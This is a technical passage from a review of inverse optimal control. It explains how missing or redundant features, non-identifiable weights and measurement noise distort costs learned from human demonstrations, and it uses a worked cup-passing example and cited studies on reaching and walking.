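log P_D(ξ) − log P(ξ | θ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Only its second term contains θ, so the weights that minimize the divergence also maximize the average log likelihood. As the number of demonstrations grows, the fit approaches the member of the family with the smallest divergence from P_D. If the family does not contain P_D, some divergence remains however many demonstrations the person gives.

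The remaining divergence is the model's entropy minus the person's, so the fit is more spread out than the person's behaviour by exactly as much as the features fail to capture. With β = 1, the average of −log P(ξ | θ) is θ · F + log Z over the person's motions and θ · E[Φ] + log Z over the model's own. F and E[Φ] are equal at the best fit, so both averages equal the model's entropy. Subtracting the person's entropy from the first average gives the divergence.

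In the cup example both features are quadratic in y, so the model's distribution is always a bell curve, with

mean = −θ₂ / (2θ₁ + θ₂),  variance = 1 / (2(2θ₁ + θ₂)),

where θ₁ is the weight on effort and θ₂ the weight on the table. Now suppose a second person passes the laptop on either side equally often, at y = 0.5 and y = −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each. Over all their motions the mean of y is 0 and the variance is 0.2525. The best fit has the same mean and variance, which takes weights of about (0.99, 0). Yet the model's most probable path is y = 0, straight into the laptop, and about 38% of its paths pass within 0.25 of the laptop's centre, where this person practically never goes. The remaining divergence is 1.6, which makes a typical demonstration about five times less probable under the model than under the person's own distribution.

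Many methods allow only weights of zero or more, on the assumption that nobody enjoys effort or seeks out collisions. Under that restriction, the first person, who always passes at 0.5 with the same standard deviation, produces the same weights of (0.99, 0). The mean of the bell curve cannot rise above zero, so the fit widens the curve until it covers 0.5. The model therefore represents a consistent detour as wide random variation around a straight line.

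### The motions that some weighting makes optimal

Other methods assume that the person moves optimally. What a feature set can express is then a set of motions: all those that minimize some weighted sum of the features. For the cup, the slope of the cost is 4θ₁y + 2θ₂(y + 1). Setting it to zero gives

y = −θ₂ / (2θ₁ + θ₂),

the same expression as the mean of the bell curve. With weights that are not negative and add up to 1, this becomes −θ₂ / (2 − θ₂), which moves from 0 to −1 as θ₂ goes from 0 to 1. The two features can therefore produce every path between the straight line and the table, and no other path. The demonstration at 0.5 is at least 0.5 away from anything the designer's cost can generate.

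For longer motions, the set of reachable paths is much thinner. Only the ratios between weights affect which motion is optimal, so n features leave n − 1 numbers to adjust. *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the optimal trajectories form a smooth surface of exactly n − 1 dimensions. Among other things, the cost terms and constraints must be twice differentiable, and the constraint gradients must be linearly independent. A recording of seven joints at 100 time steps contains 700 joint angles. Three features reach a two-dimensional surface in that 700-dimensional space, so practically every recorded motion lies off it, if only because of measurement noise.

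Dahmani and colleagues regard methods of inverse optimal control as different ways of projecting a recorded motion onto this surface. All the projections agree if the motion already lies on the surface, but otherwise they can land at different points and give different weights. The further a missing feature moves the demonstrations from the surface, the more the inferred values can depend on the algorithm as well as on the person.

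### A missing feature absorbed by a listed one

If learning may use negative weights, the misfit in the cup example disappears. With a weight of 1 on effort and −2/3 on the table, the cost is

2 + 2y² − (2/3)(y + 1)² = (4/3)(y² − y + 1),

which has its minimum at exactly y = 0.5. A maximum entropy fit to the first person's demonstrations gives (150, −100), the same ratio, with a size that reflects how consistent this person is. Anyone who reads the weights will conclude that the person dislikes the table.

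At the halfway point, a preference for room beside the laptop and a dislike of the table both push the cup towards larger y. Fitting the path requires such a push, and the table is the only listed feature that can provide it. If the weights can take either sign, a table weight of −2y/(1 + y) with an effort weight of 1 reproduces any single path on this side of the table's edge, so one demonstration can never rule out this feature set.

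The false explanation fails once the scene changes:

| Scene | Person | Weights (1, −2/3) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Laptop removed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Table moved back to y = −2, laptop in place | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Start and end moved to y = 0.5, laptop in place | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Without the laptop, the person returns to the straight path, but the model still predicts a detour. Moving the table doubles the predicted detour, although the person ignores the table. The cost with weights (1, 0) drives the cup into the laptop in the demonstrated scene but predicts the person's path perfectly when the laptop is absent. Ranking the two costs by their fit to the demonstration would therefore select the one that is worse wherever the laptop doesn't matter. Testing on held-out demonstrations would not reveal the error either, as long as the laptop and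 the table stayed in the same places.

A good fit therefore does not show that the features are right. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) found a related failure with surplus features. Under ideal conditions, the method recovered weights and gaits close to the true ones. After the researchers added distractors, cost terms absent from the true cost, the search tried weights close to the true ones but found a slightly lower trajectory error with substantial weight on the distractors. This error is more likely when features nearly duplicate each other. Squared and cubed joint torque rise and fall together, and so, less obviously, can a penalty on fluctuating muscle force and one on jerk.

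By contrast, *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) reports that irrelevant features did not influence the recovered weights for a simulated two-link arm, and that the method could identify them as irrelevant. The two results are compatible because the arm study uses parts of a trajectory that is optimal for the available features, whereas no nonnegative weights make the trajectory in the cup example optimal. The walking study proposes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which would favour explanations with few terms. Such a penalty can remove a surplus feature but cannot add a missing one, such as a laptop feature.

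Requiring nonnegative weights is more useful here because the error, which would otherwise stay hidden, shows up as a poor fit. But the constraint also assumes that people's preferences never involve negative weights. Someone who keeps away from a table because they once bruised a hip on it does have a negative weight on that feature.

### How much a missing feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on the damage. They work with a finite set of states and a true reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights w* of length one. The learner does not see the features φ but only Aφ, where A is a matrix. In the simplest case A deletes some of them. The researchers define the teaching risk as

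ρ = max w* · v,  over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The vectors v are the changes in the features that the learner cannot see, and the teaching risk ρ is the largest change in true reward that a v of length one can cause. When A deletes features, ρ is the length of the deleted part of w*. If a person gives equal weight to speed, table, laptop and distance from their own body, each weight is 0.5. Leaving out distance from the body gives a teaching risk of 0.5, and leaving out the laptop as well raises it to 0.71.

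If the learner matches the demonstrator's averages on every feature available to it, their true rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature averages. When ρ = 0, this reduces to Ziebart and colleagues' guarantee that matching the feature averages means doing as well as the demonstrator.

A small example from the same work illustrates the other extreme, where the teaching risk is 1, the maximum. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, up to a common scale, and the learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell. A perfect demonstrator heads right and then alternates between the two best cells. A learner that heads left and alternates between the two worst cells matches the one visible feature just as well. A learner with the wrong features can therefore do better, in the worst case, after watching a mediocre demonstrator, here one who alternates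 between the middle cell and the one to its right. Among fixed rules that give one move per cell, the only other way to match that demonstration is to alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left, which is bad but not the worst outcome.

Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever ρ is above zero, the truly optimal behaviour is suboptimal under every weighting of the learner's own features, except all zeros, which makes everything optimal. The proof assumes that the achievable feature averages fill a solid region with a smooth boundary. At each point of such a boundary, only one direction of weights makes that point optimal, and if that direction puts weight on the missing feature, no weighting of the learner's features makes the point optimal. The cup example doesn't meet this assumption, which is why the weights (1, −2/3) made the demonstration exactly optimal without a laptop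 feature. There, the single number y determines effort, table distance and laptop distance together. The region then has a sharp edge, where many directions of weights make the same path optimal, including one that puts no weight on the laptop.

This suggests varying the scenes in which people demonstrate. If the laptop and the table always stay in the same place, a wrong feature list can look right. If they move independently, no single weighting explains all the demonstrations, and the misfit becomes visible. (How varied scenes also help to settle the weights of a correct list is a separate matter.)

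### A test that can reject a feature set

A designer who sees a large error after learning does not know whether the features are at fault or the search missed better weights. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, address this by evaluating the feature set itself, using the distance from a recorded motion to the nearest motion that is optimal under some permitted weighting. They use nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and they assume that every feature is a convex function of the motion and that the feasible motions form a convex set.

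Their test starts by asking whether an exact fit exists. For a convex cost, a motion with zero slope in every direction is a global minimum, so without constraints the question is whether some weights satisfy

Σⱼ θⱼ ∇fⱼ(ξ) = 0,  θⱼ ≥ 0,  Σⱼ θⱼ = 1,

where fⱼ is the j-th feature and ξ the recorded motion. The gradients are known numbers, so the conditions are linear in the weights, and a linear program settles the question quickly. Constraints on the motion add further unknown multipliers, which also enter linearly.

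At y = 0.5, the slope of effort is 2 and the slope of the table feature is 3. Any permitted mixture of the two has a slope between 2 and 3, not zero, so no exact fit exists. At y = −0.25, the slopes are −1 and 1.5, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total slope of zero.

Real recordings contain noise and will almost always fail this exact test, so it is more useful to measure the distance from the recording ξ to the nearest motion that is optimal for some weights. Finding this distance means minimizing ‖ξ − x‖² over all such motions x. This problem is hard even for convex features, because x and the weights are both unknown and the optimality conditions multiply them together. A local search over the weights gives an upper bound on the distance, since any optimal motion it finds is at least as far away as the nearest one. But a large upper bound does not show that the feature set is inadequate,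 because other weights might give a closer motion.

For a guarantee in the other direction, Bečanović and colleagues restrict the features to convex quadratics and relax the problem. They replace each product of unknowns, such as xθⱼ, with a new unknown. They arrange these new unknowns in a matrix and require it to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of genuine products is. They also add inequalities that genuine products satisfy; for example, the product of two different weights from a set that sums to 1 is at most 1/4. The relaxed problem is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum. This minimum is never larger than the true squared distance, because the relaxed problem allows every genuine pair of motion and weights as well as some combinations that correspond to no real pair.

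The designer can decide how much error is acceptable and reject the feature set if the lower bound exceeds it, because no choice of weights can bring the error below that bound. For the cup, the relaxation is exact and gives a lower bound of 0.25, the square of the true distance of 0.5. A low bound does not show that the feature set is adequate, since the true distance may still be large.

In the published demonstration, the motion is just a point in the plane and the feature set consists of five quadratic functions. The researchers added random noise to one test point to make 100 points and averaged the distances that each method gave:

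| Method | Mean distance to the set of minimisers |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from the relaxation | 3.78 |
| True distance, from a grid search refined locally | 4.09 |
| Local search over the weights | 4.09 |
| Residual method | 6.98 |

The lower bound is within 8% of the true value. It proves that a designer who accepts an error of at most 3 should reject these five features. A designer who accepts an error of up to 4 should also reject them, but the bound is not tight enough to prove it.

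The residual method in the last row is popular because it is very fast. It chooses weights that bring the weighted sum of slopes at the recorded motion as close to zero as possible, without computing an optimal motion. *Inverse KKT*, by Englert and colleagues, builds on the same idea. When an exact fit exists and the recording has no noise, the residual is zero and the weights explain the motion. Otherwise the size of the residual depends on arbitrary choices such as units. For the cup, the method minimizes |2θ₁ + 3θ₂| and puts all the weight on effort, which predicts y = 0, the nearest reachable path. If effort is measured in a unit that makes its values ten times larger, the reachable paths stay the same but the slopes become 20 and 3. The method then puts all the weight on the table and predicts y = −1, three times as far from the demonstration.

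Noise causes similar trouble. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, cite earlier results for a planar two-joint arm, where very little noise led the residual method to completely different weights. They also note that researchers who use this method rarely plan a motion with the recovered weights and compare it with the recording, which would reveal the problem. Their alternative searches for the weights and the motion together, minimizing the distance to the recording subject to the optimality conditions. On a simulated reaching task, it matched the results of the nested search in about a fifteenth of the time.

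The convexity requirement seriously limits the rejection test. Penalty spheres and Gaussian bumps around obstacles are not convex, and neither are most features of hand position when written in terms of joint angles. In the cup example, the test can reject a feature list of effort and table. But adding a laptop penalty to repair the list violates the test's assumptions, so the designer cannot use the test to check the repair. Bečanović and colleagues describe extensions to costs built from the maximum of several smooth convex pieces, such as absolute deviations, and to local minima of nonconvex costs. They tried the method only on small invented examples, not on recorded human motion.

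### Testing costs that are not convex

Rouot and Lasserre (2017), in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*, drop convexity and require instead that the dynamics, constraints and costs be polynomials. Alongside a cost per unit of time L, they search for a function φ(t, x) that estimates the cost still to come from state x at time t. If x′ = f(x, u) are the dynamics, φ has to satisfy

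L + ∂φ/∂t + ∇φ · f ≥ 0

for all times, states and actions, which means that no action lowers the estimated remaining cost by more than the action itself costs. If φ is also within ε of zero at the end, and the left-hand side adds up to at most ε along the demonstration, then the demonstration costs at most 2ε more than the best possible motion. The method looks for the cost in the permitted family, and the φ, that make ε as small as possible, using polynomials of increasing degree. If ε stays high after several increases, the family of costs is probably too small.

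A high ε can also mean that φ needs a higher degree than the computer can handle. Rouot and Lasserre could solve problems with up to six or seven variables, counting time, states and actions. An arm with seven joints has 22 (time, 14 state variables and seven torques).

A feature set can also include a cost that fits any data. Suppose every motion starts at one fixed point and ends at another, and the feature set contains ∫ p · p′ dt, where p is the position of the cup. This integral is half the difference between the squared distances of the two end points from the origin, so it is the same for every path. If all the weight is on this feature, every demonstration is optimal. Adding such a feature to a bad feature set would let the set pass every test of exact fit without adding a new preference. A designer should therefore remove features that cannot vary between paths before trusting a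 good fit.

### Wrong features in a linear-quadratic task

A learned reward can serve its purpose even when its feature set misses part of the true reward. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, tested this on a simulated building with eight zones. One agent, the follower, runs the heating and cooling through four controls. Another, the leader, sets insulation and airflow to keep its own costs low. The leader does not know the follower's reward, so it repeatedly infers that reward from the follower's behaviour, predicts how the follower would respond to a change, and adjusts the building.

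In this linear-quadratic task, the next temperatures are a linear function of the current temperatures and controls plus random noise, and the follower's reward is minus a weighted sum of squares. The true weights on the squared temperature deviations range from 0.1 in the two corridors to 30 in one office. The researchers then gave the leader feature lists with different kinds of errors and measured its return, where values closer to zero are better.

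| Condition | Leader's mean return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| True reward also contains products of two zones' deviations, leader has only squares | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three largest temperature weights held at their true values | −141.4 |
| Three weights that barely affect the data held at wrong values | −129.9 |
| Two surplus features | −131.8 |
| Five surplus features | −130.9 |
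| Leader ignores how the follower will respond | −153.2 |

Leaving out the products made almost no difference to the return. The comparison with the top row is loose because the follower's true reward differs between the two conditions, but the leader clearly did not need the products to influence the follower. Kusaka and colleagues attribute the small difference to a step that discards directions in which the data hardly vary, which smooths the estimated reward. Heat also flows between neighbouring zones, so squares of single deviations can probably replace some of the missing products. Surplus features lowered the leader's return by one or two points.

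The largest loss came when the researchers fixed three weights at their true values to see what happens when learning can adjust only the rest. Those three make up about 80% of the total weight on temperature. Elsewhere in the study, the leader did well with estimates far smaller than the true weights, because smaller weights kept its updates stable. Fixing the largest weights at their true values probably removed that advantage.

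The leader's return is thus a poor measure of how well the leader knows what the follower wants. A comparison agent that knew the true reward exactly, including the product terms, scored between −171.4 and −155.8, far below the leader with the incomplete feature list, because the steep true reward led its updates into a poor local optimum. When the researchers fixed three weights at 1 each, although their true values were 8, 3 and 8, the return fell by less than half a point. These errors hardly affected how well the leader adjusted this building, even though the learned reward understated two of the follower's priorities eightfold.

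## When different weights explain the same motions

Even if the features can express the person's cost, learning can return the wrong weights, because several weightings may make the same motions optimal. The weights are identifiable when only one weighting, up to a common scale, is consistent with the data.

For the cup, a complete list needs the laptop feature that the designer forgot:

effort = 2 + 2y²,  table = (y + 1)²,  laptop = (1.5 − y)²,

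where the laptop feature is zero for y above 1.5. Let the person's true weights be (1, 0, 1), so that effort and the laptop count equally and the table does not count. The best path is again y = 0.5.

### Counting independent equations

At an optimal motion, the weighted slopes of the features cancel. Let G be the matrix of these slopes, with one column for each feature and one row for each number in the motion that can change. The optimality condition is then Gθ = 0. The cup's path has only one such number, y, so each scene contributes one row:

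| Scene and demonstrated path | Effort | Table | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: as before, y = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| B: table moved back to −2, y = 0.5 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| C: table at −1, laptop removed, y = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0 |

In scene C the best path is y = 0, and the person strays from it slightly. The rank of G is the number of independent equations among its rows. Comparing this rank with the number of features, m (3 here), shows how far the demonstrations determine the weights.

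Scene A alone gives a matrix of rank 1, and its equation 2θ₁ + 3θ₂ − 2θ₃ = 0 has many solutions. They include the true weights (1, 0, 1), the weights (0, 2, 3), which ignore effort, and (1, −2/3, 0), the false explanation from the feature list without a laptop. Whenever the rank is below m − 1, many weightings fit exactly, though some weights may still be fairly well determined. If all three weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, the laptop's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.6, while effort's can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The choice of weights matters once the laptop is removed, because the true weights then predict a straight path, while (0, 2, 3) predicts that the cup will be at the table's edge.

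Adding scene B brings the rank to 2. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2θ₂ = 0, so the table's weight is zero, and the weights on effort and the laptop are equal. At rank m − 1, there is exactly one solution up to scale.

Adding scene C raises the rank to 3. Its equation is 0.4θ₁ + 2.2θ₂ = 0. Since θ₂ is already zero, θ₁ must be zero too, and then so must θ₃. At rank m only all-zero weights satisfy the condition, so the demonstrations have no exact explanation. If the person had passed at y = 0 in scene C, the row would have been (0, 2, 0) and the rank would have stayed at 2. A lapse of 0.1 in y therefore has the same effect on the rank as a feature set that excludes the true cost.

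Each active constraint on the motion, such as a hand that must end on a bar, adds a column containing the constraint's slopes, along with an unknown multiplier. An inequality constraint that the motion does not touch has a multiplier of zero, so it adds no column. With k active constraints, the weights and multipliers are unique up to scale when the rank is m + k − 1. Dahmani and colleagues require at least this rank everywhere on their surface of optimal trajectories.

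A solution θ of Gθ = 0 also needs checking, because −θ is a solution too, and under −θ the demonstrated motion may be the worst one available. Bečanović and colleagues (2024) point out that with nonconvex costs, the condition can also hold at a saddle point.

### What the scatter of demonstrations adds

The equation Gθ = 0 uses only the slopes of the features at a motion, whereas the maximum entropy model also uses how much the demonstrations vary. Suppose someone carries a cup along a straight line, and the two features are the squared sideways and vertical deviations from that line. Both features are at their minimum on the straight path, so both columns of G are zero and any nonnegative weights make the path optimal. In the maximum entropy model, each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its deviation. If the standard deviation is 4 cm sideways and 1 cm vertically, the vertical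 weight is 16 times the sideways weight.

In the exact model, the weights are unique when no weighted sum of the features, with weights not all zero, is constant over the possible trajectories. The curvature of the log likelihood along a direction v in the space of weights is minus the variance of v · Φ. If that variance is positive for every nonzero v, the log likelihood is strictly concave and has at most one maximum. If v · Φ always equals some constant c, adding v to the weights multiplies every trajectory's unnormalized probability by exp(−c), with β = 1, and the normalizing constant cancels this factor. With several scenes, uniqueness fails only if the same weighted sum is constant within every scene, though the constant may differ between scenes.

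In scene A there is such a sum:

−2.5 × effort + 3 × table + 2 × laptop = 2.5

for every path with y below 1.5. The weights (10, 0, 10), (0, 12, 18) and (15, −6, 6) therefore all describe the same bell curve, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.13. (Paths beyond 1.5 break the tie in principle, but this person would practically never take one.) Scatter has narrowed the solutions from a plane to a line, because it fixes the overall size of the weights. It cannot do more, since a bell curve has only a mean and a variance and there are three weights to find. Scene B breaks the tie, because moving the table changes the table feature and the sum is no longer constant.

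The extra information is reliable only if the assumption about human error is correct. Someone may drift sideways because sideways movements are harder to control, and the model would then give sideways drift too little weight. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) object to maximum entropy methods on these grounds in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, since real behaviour need not follow the exponential distribution those methods assume.

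### Common causes of ambiguity

The data determine only the product of the weights and the confidence parameter β, and measurement error also affects the estimate of this product. If sensor noise doubles the variance of y in the cup recordings, every fitted weight halves. It therefore makes sense to compare two people only by the ratios among each person's weights, unless there is separate evidence about how consistent each person is.

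Features can also be nearly proportional. For a minimum jerk reach over distance D in time T, squared velocity integrates to (10/7)D²/T and squared acceleration to (120/7)D²/T³, which is 12/T² times as large. If a method only compares reaches of this shape that last one second, a cost that puts a weight of 12 on squared velocity alone gives each reach the same value as a cost that puts a weight of 1 on squared acceleration alone. But the two costs lead to different motions when a robot plans from scratch.

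Different weights can explain the same motion even when the method considers every possible alternative. Away from the end points, the gradient of the squared-velocity cost with respect to position p is −2p″, and the gradient of the squared-acceleration cost is 2p⁗. When someone wipes a table back and forth at a single frequency ω, p″ = −ω²p and p⁗ = ω⁴p, so the acceleration column of G is ω² times the velocity column. Reaches of different durations, or wiping at two frequencies, would distinguish the two features.

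Bečanović and colleagues found this problem in a simulated reach by a two-joint arm. The candidate features were joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and torque change. They added noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to each joint and fitted the weights to one noisy trajectory at a time. Trajectory error grew in proportion to the noise, and most noise levels caused no large error in the weights. At some levels, however, the weights had large errors even though the recovered trajectory matched the true one well. The researchers attribute this to correlated features, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, because shifting weight between them barely changes the optimal motion and the small change can fit the noise slightly better.

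A feature may also be constant without looking it, as ∫ p · p′ dt was for motions with fixed end points. Suppose the designer rewards progress at each step, defined as the distance to the goal before the step minus the distance after it. Added up over the motion, all the intermediate distances cancel:

Σₜ (dₜ − dₜ₊₁) = d₀ − d_T.

If every motion starts at the same place and ends at the goal, this sum is the same for all of them, so its weight has no effect. A fit without a penalty on the weights will then return the weight's starting value, which a reader may mistake for a finding. The progress term in Morales and Ferreri's vehicle cost does not have this problem because their three-second candidate motions end at different places.

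Sometimes the dynamics make a combination of features cancel in this way. Let x be a room's deviation from its preferred temperature and u the heating, with x′ = u − x. Then

∫ (xu − x²) dt = ∫ x x′ dt = ½(x_T² − x₀²),

which is constant when the first and last temperatures are fixed. Raising the weight on xu and lowering the weight on x² by the same amount changes nothing, although each feature varies from one motion to the next. *Injectivity of the inverse optimal control problem for control-affine systems* treats such questions for quadratic costs and dynamics that, like these, are linear in the action apart from a term that depends only on the state. It gives a general approach to whether the cost is unique and works out the exceptions for a special subclass.

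The clearance weight is hard to learn when few of the model's likely motions would pass near an obstacle. If there is no obstacle in the room, the clearance feature is zero for every motion and no method can learn its weight. If there is one in a far corner, the maximum entropy model learns very little. Suppose that with no weight on clearance, 1% of the model's motions would enter the penalty zone. Raising the weight without limit rules those motions out and makes each of the others 1/0.99 times as probable. Ten demonstrations that all stay clear then become about 11% more probable in total, which is hardly enough to tell a cautious person from an indifferent one. A robot that uses the resulting weight in a crowded kitchen is relying mostly on the weight's starting value or the regularization penalty.

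### Varied scenes, normalised weights and L1 penalties

Demonstrations in varied scenes add equations, as scene B did. Bečanović and colleagues also plan to fit several motions at once to avoid the errors they found. The added equations help only if the slopes change relative to each other. Moving the table alone changes them in this way, but moving the whole arrangement a metre to the left produces the same row again. Combining scenes also assumes that the person's weights stay the same across them. If someone becomes more careful when the table is crowded, the combined matrix can reach rank m even though the features are right in each scene separately.

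Normalising the weights, for example by making them add up to 1, excludes the all-zero solution and fixes the scale. The other ambiguities remain, since (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) both add up to 1 and both explain scene A. Making the weights add up to 1 also assumes that the true weights don't add up to zero, and the alternative of setting one weight to 1 assumes that its feature matters to the person.

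An L1 penalty subtracts a multiple of Σ|θᵢ| from the log likelihood, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues used one to select features in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013). Among weightings that fit equally well, a small penalty picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For the three solutions in scene A the sums are:

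| Weights (effort, table, laptop) | Sum of absolute values | Sum with the table feature in a unit that makes it ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 10) | 20 | 20 |
| (0, 12, 18) | 30 | 19.2 |
| (15, −6, 6) | 27 | 21.6 |

In the original units, the L1 penalty selects the true weights from the line of solutions. In the last column, a change of units shrinks the weight on the table feature to a tenth, and the penalty selects an explanation in which the person likes the table and does not mind effort. Using an L1 penalty therefore assumes that few features matter and that the units make their weights comparable. If two features are nearly identical, the penalty may also keep the wrong one.

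### Rank tests along the trajectory

In a long motion, an action affects every later state, so the equations for neighbouring time steps are linked. *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2013) handles this with costates, which measure how much the remaining cost would change if the current state changed slightly. Its version of the residual method fits the weights and costates together, and it needs complete trajectories because the costates depend on what happens later.

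Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, which also contains the two-link arm discussed earlier, reduce the unknowns so that part of a recording can suffice. They eliminate every costate except one at the end of the observed stretch, which stands for the effect of the unseen future. With m features and n state variables, the remaining condition is

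H · (weights, final costate) = 0,

where the recovery matrix H has m + n columns and gains one row per action variable at each time step. Rank m + n − 1 gives the weights up to scale if the list contains the true features. A lower rank means that the observations so far do not settle the weights, and full rank suggests that a feature is missing.

Under a mild condition on the dynamics, the rank never falls as the stretch gets longer, so a program can add one time step at a time and stop when the rank is high enough. The minimum number of steps is (m + n − 1) divided by the number of action variables, rounded up. For an arm with seven torques, 14 state variables and seven features, that is three steps. Real motions may need many more, because a stretch where little happens doesn't add much information.

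The researchers illustrate this with a simulated system that has two state variables, one action and three features. Its motion dies down within about the first ten of 100 time steps. Earlier methods that use optimality conditions needed 25 steps of data when observation began at step 1, but 60 when it began at step 3. When observation began later still, they settled on wrong weights until the data reached the end of the motion. The recovery matrix gave the right weights after about 20 steps from every starting point. This test had no measurement noise, and the method was given the dynamics and the right features.

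Jin and colleagues also prove that if a feature list allows two different explanations of the whole trajectory, the rank stays below m + n − 1 however long the observation lasts. A designer who adds many features to avoid omitting one may therefore make the weights impossible to recover from that motion.

Noise complicates every rank test, since a small error usually makes the rank full. Singular values are more informative than the rank. The smallest singular value, σ₁, is the shortest length that Gθ can have when θ has length one, so it measures the misfit of the best weights. The next one, σ₂, is the smallest misfit among directions at right angles to the best. For scenes A, B and C together, σ₁ is 0.17 and σ₂ is 1.27, and the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.12, 0.76). The person's lapse of 0.1 has reduced the laptop's weight relative to effort by about a quarter. Jin and colleagues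 accept the weights only if σ₂/σ₁ exceeds a threshold, which the designer has to choose. This ratio is infinite for perfect data and 7.4 here.

Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022), in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, similarly use singular values to judge whether recovered weights are reliable, and check these judgments against known weights in simulations at different noise levels. They simulate the two-joint arm on which the residual method failed, and Bečanović and colleagues put the noise at only 0.1 degrees.

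A related approach replaces the recording with the nearest trajectory that satisfies the conditions exactly. An earlier version required the determinant of JᵀJ to be zero, where J is G with the constraint columns added. Because that determinant is never negative, its gradient is zero wherever the requirement holds, and Dahmani and colleagues show that this leaves gradient-based solvers without a usable direction. They instead search over weights that add up to 1 and compute how the optimal motion changes with them. On recordings of human arms, their method reproduced the motion about as accurately as the usual nested search, or more accurately, in roughly a quarter of the time. This comparison measured the fit to the motion, which can be good even when the weights are wrong.

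### Consistency under noise

An estimator is consistent if its error disappears as the amount of data grows. The residual method does not have this property when measurements are noisy. Suppose the person passes the laptop at exactly y = 0.5 every time, but the recordings have an error e with standard deviation σ. With only effort and the laptop as features, the weighted slope at a recorded path is

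2θ₁ − 2θ₂ + e(4θ₁ + 2θ₂).

The average of its square is (2θ₁ − 2θ₂)² + σ²(4θ₁ + 2θ₂)². The second term penalises the effort weight more than the laptop weight, because effort's slope changes faster with y. If the weights add up to 1, the minimum is at θ₁ = (2 − σ²)/(4 + σ²). With σ = 0.3, the estimated effort weight is 0.47 instead of 0.50, and more recordings will not correct this error. Minimising the distance between predicted and recorded paths avoids the error in this example, since the recorded paths still average 0.5.

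Two recent results establish a form of consistency for nonlinear systems. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, consider a system with random disturbances and a person who minimises the expected sum of future costs, each discounted by a factor α per step. Like Rouot and Lasserre, they search for the weights together with an estimate of the remaining cost, here V(x). For each state x and action a, the optimality gap is

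ψ(x, a) = cost(x, a) + α · E[V(next state)] − V(x).

The method minimizes the average of ψ over the demonstrated states and actions while requiring ψ to be nonnegative everywhere. To exclude constant costs, under which everything is optimal, it also requires ψ to add up to at least 1 over all states and actions. Using polynomials for ψ and V makes the problem convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

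Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the average gap goes to zero with probability one as the polynomial degrees and the number of demonstrations grow. They assume that the features and the dynamics are known, that the features and transition probabilities vary smoothly enough, and that states and actions lie in a bounded box. The demonstrations must start from points throughout the state space, contain error-free records of states and actions, and come from someone who acts optimally by a fixed rule.

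The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues allows measurement noise if the noise is independent of the motion and has a known distribution. The method corrects averages for this noise before estimating the weights. For instance, the average square of a noisy measurement exceeds the true average square by the noise variance, which can be subtracted. The proof also covers deterministic dynamics, which the 2025 assumptions exclude. It requires the observed stretch to include every state that the person would visit later with appreciable probability.

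Both theorems concern the optimality gap. The 2025 study adds that the normalised weights converge to the true ones if the weights are unique up to scale, but leaves to future research when that condition holds. It gives the example of a person who always does nothing, where uniqueness fails because doing nothing is optimal for a cost of a² and also for a⁴. Similarly, in scene A, a method could converge to (0, 12, 18) with no optimality gap and still send the cup to the table once the laptop is gone.

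When the features' effects can be told apart, the estimated weights can be very accurate. Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a linear system with two state variables, one action and a squared-cost feature for each. In each of 100 trials with random true weights, the method received 256 trajectories of ten steps, with measurement noise about a sixth as large as the spread of the starting states. With the weight vectors scaled to length one, the errors in the two state weights averaged close to zero, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.012. By contrast, a person who guides a robot arm by hand usually gives only a handful of demonstrations, from nearly the same starting point each time.

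## Comparing feature sets on human reaching, walking and driving

A real person's true weights are unknown, so researchers judge a feature set by how closely motions planned with the learned cost function match recorded ones. The result depends on which features they compare, the distance measure, the model of the body, and whether they fit and test on the same recordings.

### Pointing at a bar

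Many of the costs proposed for human reaching predict nearly the same path between two fixed points. To tell these costs apart, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) left the end point free in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*. Twenty seated people looked at a tall vertical bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it at any height they liked. Each made 20 movements from each of five arm postures, for a total of 2,000 movements.

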